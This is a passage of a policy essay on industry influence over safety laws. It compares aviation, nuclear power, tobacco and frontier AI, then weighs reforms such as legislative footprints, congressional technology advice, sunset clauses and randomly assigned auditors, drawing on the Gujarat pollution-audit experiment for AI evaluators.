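The law also had benefits. It banned candy-like flavors in cigarettes, though not menthol, and restricted marketing to young people. It also gave states and cities back the power to limit cigarette advertising, which the 1965 law had taken away. Glantz and colleagues accept that the law had many strengths but argue that Congress could have passed a better one, because health groups had negotiated its terms years before the 2008 election brought in a more sympathetic government. Hashim made much the same objection to the timing of Anthropic's federal draft.

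About one in five American adults smoked in 2009, compared with about one in nine in the early 2020s. That is a large fall, but the rate had already halved since the mid-1960s, and taxes, smoking bans and e-cigarettes also contributed. Philip Morris still sold nearly half of the country's cigarettes more than a decade after the law. This fits the complaint that the law froze the market, although the company had led the market for years and might have kept its position anyway.

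If the law was captured at all, this was probably weak capture, since the public seems better off with the law than without it. But safety laws don't always need industry support to pass. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on all flights to and from the United States in 2000, despite vehement opposition from tobacco companies. Glantz and colleagues call this the one unequivocal public health victory over tobacco in Congress.

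### What might make the difference

Four conditions could explain why industry help worked better in aviation.

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | Tobacco | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies profit from public trust | Yes | Partly | Yes, but the product stays deadly | Partly |
| Harm is visible and traceable | Yes | For a major accident | In statistics, but rarely for one smoker | For some harms |
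| Rival interests take part | Yes | Very little | Yes | Yes |
| An agency can tighten the rules | Yes | Safety rules, but not the cap | Yes, within limits | Under some laws |

Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and three laws can cover at most three of them. The comparison can suggest which conditions matter but can't prove it, especially because people disagree about whether the nuclear law turned out well.

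**Public trust.** Philip Morris wanted public trust as much as any airline did, and in 1996 it started Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan to restore its reputation as a "responsible company". An airline could keep that trust only by crashing less, but a cigarette company could gain it from FDA oversight while its product kept killing people who used it as intended. Wanting public trust is therefore too broad a condition. The company must profit from making the product safer, not just from making it look safer.

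AI developers meet that narrower condition for everyday failures. A business will stop paying for a model that leaks its data or makes expensive mistakes. But customers can't easily tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and a developer that skips testing for this can release its model sooner. Companies may therefore give better advice on rules about reliability than on rules about catastrophic risk.

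**Visible harm.** Everyone could see a plane crash, though MacCracken's office at first kept its findings about the causes secret, and newspapers had to press for their release. A reactor meltdown would also be obvious, but a cancer that appeared 20 years later might have another cause. By 2009 the harm from smoking was among the best documented in medicine, yet Philip Morris still got favorable clauses. Legislators can have good evidence of a danger and still not know which clause will let a company avoid responsibility for it.

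Some AI harms are easy to see, such as dangerous advice in a chatbot conversation that the user saved. Others are hard to trace, such as a cyberattack that leaves no sign of which model the attacker used. Aviation officials could also learn from experience, since airlines had 15 fatal accidents in 1927 and 1928 alone. Lawmakers who want to prevent an AI catastrophe can't wait for enough accidents to calculate a rate, so they depend more on developers' own tests and incident reports.

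**Rival interests.** Before the aviation law passed, a presidential board heard 99 witnesses, half of them fliers. Officials then consulted pilots, airlines, manufacturers and the military on the first regulations, although it is less clear who represented passengers. The nuclear power bill largely lacked rival interests, because utilities and equipment makers both wanted protection, and it met little opposition. Rival companies did fight over the tobacco bill, and health groups helped negotiate it, but the industry still kept a favorable exemption for existing products. R.J. Reynolds wanted to protect its business from Philip Morris, not to make the law stricter.

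Frontier AI has many rival interests, including competing developers, start-ups, unions and safety groups. Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite sides on SB 1047. But the tobacco case is a warning against treating corporate rivals as substitutes for the public, because they may agree that damages should be limited even when they disagree about who should bear a cost.

**Power to tighten the rules.** The aviation law let officials write detailed rules within months, but it also let them relax those rules. Time's *Aeronautics* reports that about 100 manufacturers and operators met MacCracken's successor when sales were poor, and that the manufacturers asked for looser rules on student pilots. The Atomic Energy Commission could strengthen safety requirements, but only Congress could raise the liability cap.

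Tobacco regulation shows that a legal power may achieve little in practice. The 2009 law provided for large picture warnings on cigarette packs. The FDA proposed some in 2011, but a court struck them down in 2012 after cigarette companies sued. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* records that the FDA issued new ones in 2020 and that the companies were still winning delays in December 2022.

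New York's AI law and the FRONTIER Act provide for agency rulemaking, while California's SB 53 and Anthropic's leaked draft mostly leave changes to legislators. An agency with rulemaking power will also need the staff and legal authority to defend its rules in court.

Aviation doesn't support adding a fifth condition that the regulator should not also promote the industry. The *Air Commerce Act* (U.S. Congress, 1926) made it the duty of the Secretary of Commerce to "foster air commerce", and the same department enforced the safety rules. This worked well enough at first, when safer planes were also the best way to sell tickets. It worked less well when the department had to investigate accidents it might have helped cause, and an independent body eventually took over the investigations. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both give the Commerce Department a central role in AI safety,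 and promoting American business is still part of its mission.

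## How can a legislature use what companies know and still write its own rules?

Legislators can use a company's text more safely if they know who wrote it and have someone to check it. Few legislatures have managed both, and there is little evidence of how much either improves laws. The best evidence is for a narrower reform. An experiment in India tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors.

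### Saying who supplied the text

When the House voted on the bill that Citigroup had helped write, Kildee said nobody had told him where the language came from. He couldn't have found out from federal lobbying reports. Lobbyists must report each quarter roughly how much they earned or spent and which issues and bills they worked on, but they don't have to attach a draft or say which clause they wanted. A company that wrote an entire bill can therefore file much the same report as one that phoned an aide about it.

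One proposed remedy is a "legislative footprint", a list published with a bill of those who gave input on it. Martini (2013), a review for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, found that none of the countries it covered made footprints compulsory. The European Parliament's version was voluntary at first, according to Greens/EFA's *European Parliament moves forward on transparency of decision-making and impact of lobbyists*, and later became compulsory for rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through committee.

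The European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure concerning the declaration of input* (2025) records that members voted 653 to none in June 2025 to reword the rule on what rapporteurs must declare. Rapporteurs must now list the lobbyists and foreign officials who gave them input. The old wording covered any "entities or persons", so a private citizen who sends advice may no longer appear. The list only has to include names, so a reader can't tell what anyone requested.

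Germany has a more ambitious rule, the "executive footprint", which since June 2024 has required federal ministries to explain in each bill they draft how far lobbyists contributed "substantially" to its content. Allianz für Lobbytransparenz's *Alibi-Fußspur statt echtem exekutiven Fußabdruck* (2025) reports on a check of the first 120 bills by a coalition of business associations and transparency groups. Ninety did not mention the footprint, about 22 denied any substantial influence, and only four named the lobbyists. *Exekutiver Fußabdruck* (Polat, Mihalic and colleagues, 2025), a parliamentary question from the Greens, cites a later count in which 13 of 91 bills gave any information about lobbyists' influence.

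The word "substantially" causes much of the problem because it lets a ministry decide whether its own contacts mattered. A ministry could easily consider a one-word change to a definition too small to report. In *Zusammenstellung “Exekutiver Fußabdruck”*, Lange, Siever and Loeckel (2026), who work for three watchdog groups, want to abolish or at least reform that test. They found three good examples of footprints, but none met all their demands.

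Two regulators in Peru publish something more useful, a "matrix of comments". According to von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, the matrix shows who commented on a proposed rule, what they said, and whether the regulator accepted each comment and why. Outsiders could compare Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 with the final text only because the company's letter was public. With a matrix, they could do the same for every company that commented.

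A legislature could require a bill's sponsors to publish any outside draft they used. The file already exists, so publishing it would take almost no work. Some lobbyists would make their suggestions by phone instead, and a developer might hold back useful security details if it expected them to become public. The rule could let sponsors remove those details but not the proposed wording.

### Staff who can check a draft

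Publishing a draft helps only if someone reads it closely. Hertel-Fernandez found that legislators with fewer resources relied more on ALEC's model bills, though that correlation can't prove that hiring staff would reduce copying. Sharing the review work would at least save time. If 40 offices each spent 20 hours checking the same model bill, that would take 800 hours. A central team could check it once and warn all 40 about a loophole.

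The Office of Technology Assessment was a central source of technical advice for Congress until Congress cut off its funding in 1995. The office studied technologies and policy options, so it could tell a committee whether a test was feasible and leave the members to decide whether to require it. Several attempts to revive it have failed. According to FAS's *A New Push for the Office of Technology Assessment* (2010), Representative Rush Holt asked for $2.5 million to restart the office and expected its budget to grow to about $35 million a year. Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported that 34 House Democrats requested $6 million in May 2025. Even adjusted for inflation, the $35 million budget Holt expected would be well below the $100 million in commitments with which Leading the Future started its campaign against state AI rules.

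The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, took over some of this work in 2007. AIP, a federation of physics societies, counted eight GAO technology assessments after that, on topics such as climate engineering and neutron detectors. It quotes Vern Ehlers, a Republican congressman and physicist, who thought Congress had managed without the old office "not particularly well, but not particularly badly either".

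Congress also controls the GAO's budget. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 per cent cut, according to *OTA*, a page from CSRL, a group that wants the old office back. A committee vote is not law, but a new majority can dismantle Congress's own expertise, as one did in 1995. Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* recommends both a larger GAO team and a revived office, each with its own specialties. Two bodies would cost more than one but might be harder to close.

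Hiring is difficult even with a budget, because AI companies pay much more than governments. Some governments borrow company staff temporarily, an arrangement called secondment. Von Knebel reports mixed evidence on movement between government and industry. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, but commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their last year in office. A borrowed engineer could safely explain how a test works, but shouldn't write the definition that determines whether their employer has to run it.

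### Drafts from other groups

A company's text is most influential when nobody has offered another one. A legislature could invite a union, a university or a safety group to draft an alternative, then compare the two texts clause by clause. A legislator who had seen Workday's term "controlling factor" beside a broader one would have known that the company's definition was a choice of the narrower term.

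The Lawyers' Committee has shown that advocates can write a complete AI bill, but many groups can't afford to. Canada's energy regulator pays non-industry groups and individuals to prepare evidence and take part in hearings, according to von Knebel. A legislature could do the same for bills, for instance with a $50,000 grant to pay a lawyer and an engineer for a few weeks. Wei and colleagues also recommend more access for civil society and independent funding. However, nobody seems to have tested whether paying for rival drafts produces better laws.

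These groups also have funders and aims of their own. A union wants to protect its members' jobs, and a safety group may give too little weight to the cost of its proposals. The funder can be an AI company, as when Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. Some industry-funded groups pose as grassroots movements.

The same disclosure rules should therefore apply to everyone who supplies text. Bulgaria's government took a similar view in 2026, when several respondents to a consultation on its lobbying bill wanted separate treatment for public-interest advocacy. The government refused, citing international standards, according to BCNL's *What is interest representation and how will it be regulated in Bulgaria*.

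A legislator can learn from a rival group's draft without trusting the group. If a safety group points out that a company's bill exempts models used only inside the company, staff can check the clause themselves. But rival groups alone may not be enough. In Wen's study of ride-hailing laws, opposing lobbyists were a much weaker check than a public hearing.

### Laws that legislators can correct

Even a careful legislature will get some details wrong, and advances in AI can make a good definition obsolete. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the example of computing thresholds. Early rules focused on the computing power used in pre-training, the first and once the dominant stage of building a model. Companies now get better results from later training and from "test-time compute", the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. A system below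 a training threshold could therefore be more capable than one above it. Brundage and colleagues want any audit threshold to be changeable.

Rulemaking authority lets an agency make such a change without a new law. Critics reply that companies can capture an agency too. Von Knebel says Boeing lobbied successfully to certify more of its own work, and that this contributed to the 737 MAX disasters. An agency can also abuse its discretion, which Anthropic tried to prevent in its federal draft.

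A legislature would do better to limit an agency's discretion than to remove it. Removing it wouldn't prevent capture, because companies can influence statutes too. The legislature could let the agency set the computing threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 calculations, require it to publish its evidence, and allow developers to challenge the decision in court. The range would stop a captured official from exempting every developer or a vindictive one from extending the law to every start-up. However, legislators would have to vote again if the range itself proved wrong.

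A sunset date ends a law, or part of one, unless the legislature renews it. Germany's milder version requires ministries to evaluate any law with significant compliance costs after three to five years, according to SGI, a project that compares how countries govern themselves. Ministries can choose their own methods, so the quality of the evaluations varies, and an unfavorable one doesn't end the law.

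The effect of a real sunset depends largely on who gains if Congress does nothing. If developers' safety duties expire after three years but preemption of state laws continues, companies could get rid of the duties by blocking a renewal. If preemption expires and the duties continue, companies have to ask Congress to extend preemption, and Congress can demand something in return. The Great American AI Act would have ended both after three years, so in a deadlock companies would have lost their protection from state laws but also been freed from the federal duties.

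Congress can also set minimum standards that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage. If the federal harm threshold were too high, one state could set a lower one and others could watch the results, much as some states moved first on safer cigarettes. Amodei has said that federal AI law should mainly set such a minimum.

With a federal floor, developers would still face different rules in different states. Congress could reduce that burden by making every state accept the same report format, even if some asked for extra tests. Members who insist on preemption might also vote against a floor.

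### The Gujarat experiment

A legislature that requires independent audits can still get bad information if companies hire the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year.

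The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants could shop for a lenient auditor. They paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

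The experiment covered 473 plants around two large cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

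Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. The table compares auditors' reports with these independent checks. Its last two rows are for particulates, a form of air pollution.

| | Plant hired the auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
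| Independent readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, as the last two rows show.

Plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary between plants. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

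The regulator's penalties probably explain why mainly the dirtiest plants responded. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in more than 70 per cent of cases. It did so in less than 10 per cent of cases when the reading was up to one and a half times the limit, so plants with small violations had little to fear from an honest report.

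Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures tentative. They also can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The test lasted only two years, and auditors and the colleges might eventually have started to collude.

Gujarat's regulator adopted much of the system in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. India's 2025 national audit rules also provide for random assignment, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, but they leave payment to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts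 of pollution authorities* (2025) says that nearly half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant, so even honest reports may have little effect.

### Would it work for AI evaluators?

AI evaluators have a similar conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues say that developers usually negotiate confidential contracts with evaluators and can influence what the evaluators test and publish. An evaluator who wants access to a developer's next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, so they could benefit from the audits they recommend, but their account of the incentives is convincing.

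Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, because there are so few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized AI safety evaluators employ only a few hundred people worldwide, many of them in government institutes. The private groups often specialize. Apollo Research mainly tests for deception, for example, and SecureBio for biological risks. An agency could assign a lead evaluator at random and let it hire the specialists it needs. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator of a frontier developer surely would.

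Repeating the measurements is an even bigger problem. Two competent teams can measure pollution from the same chimney and get similar results. Evaluators have no equally settled way to measure whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and their results depend on how hard they try. A second team could catch invented results by repeating a fixed set of tests on a stored copy of the model. But a bonus for matching the second team might discourage evaluators from looking for dangers that the fixed tests miss.

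Assigning an evaluator to a developer also doesn't guarantee the evaluator access. A Gujarat auditor mostly needed access to a chimney or a waste pipe, while an AI evaluator may need internal test results and a version of the model without its safeguards. A developer that can delay or refuse that access still has power over an evaluator it didn't choose. The law would have to specify what access evaluators get and give an agency a way to enforce it.

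Paying evaluators centrally is the easiest part to copy. If ten evaluations cost $5 million each and the developers had $100 billion in combined revenue, a levy of 0.05 per cent would cover the cost. Brundage and colleagues also discuss payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they think there is too little evidence to recommend one system. Anthropic's June framework suggested paying evaluators from a pooled fund and assigning them at random, though its leaked draft would have let developers pay them.

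Someone must also decide who may join the pool of evaluators. Von Knebel says the leading credit rating agencies lobbied American regulators for an official designation that kept competitors out, and that the resulting oligopoly contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. A licensing body for AI evaluators could avoid this by admitting any group that passes a published competence test and removing those whose work fails later inspections.
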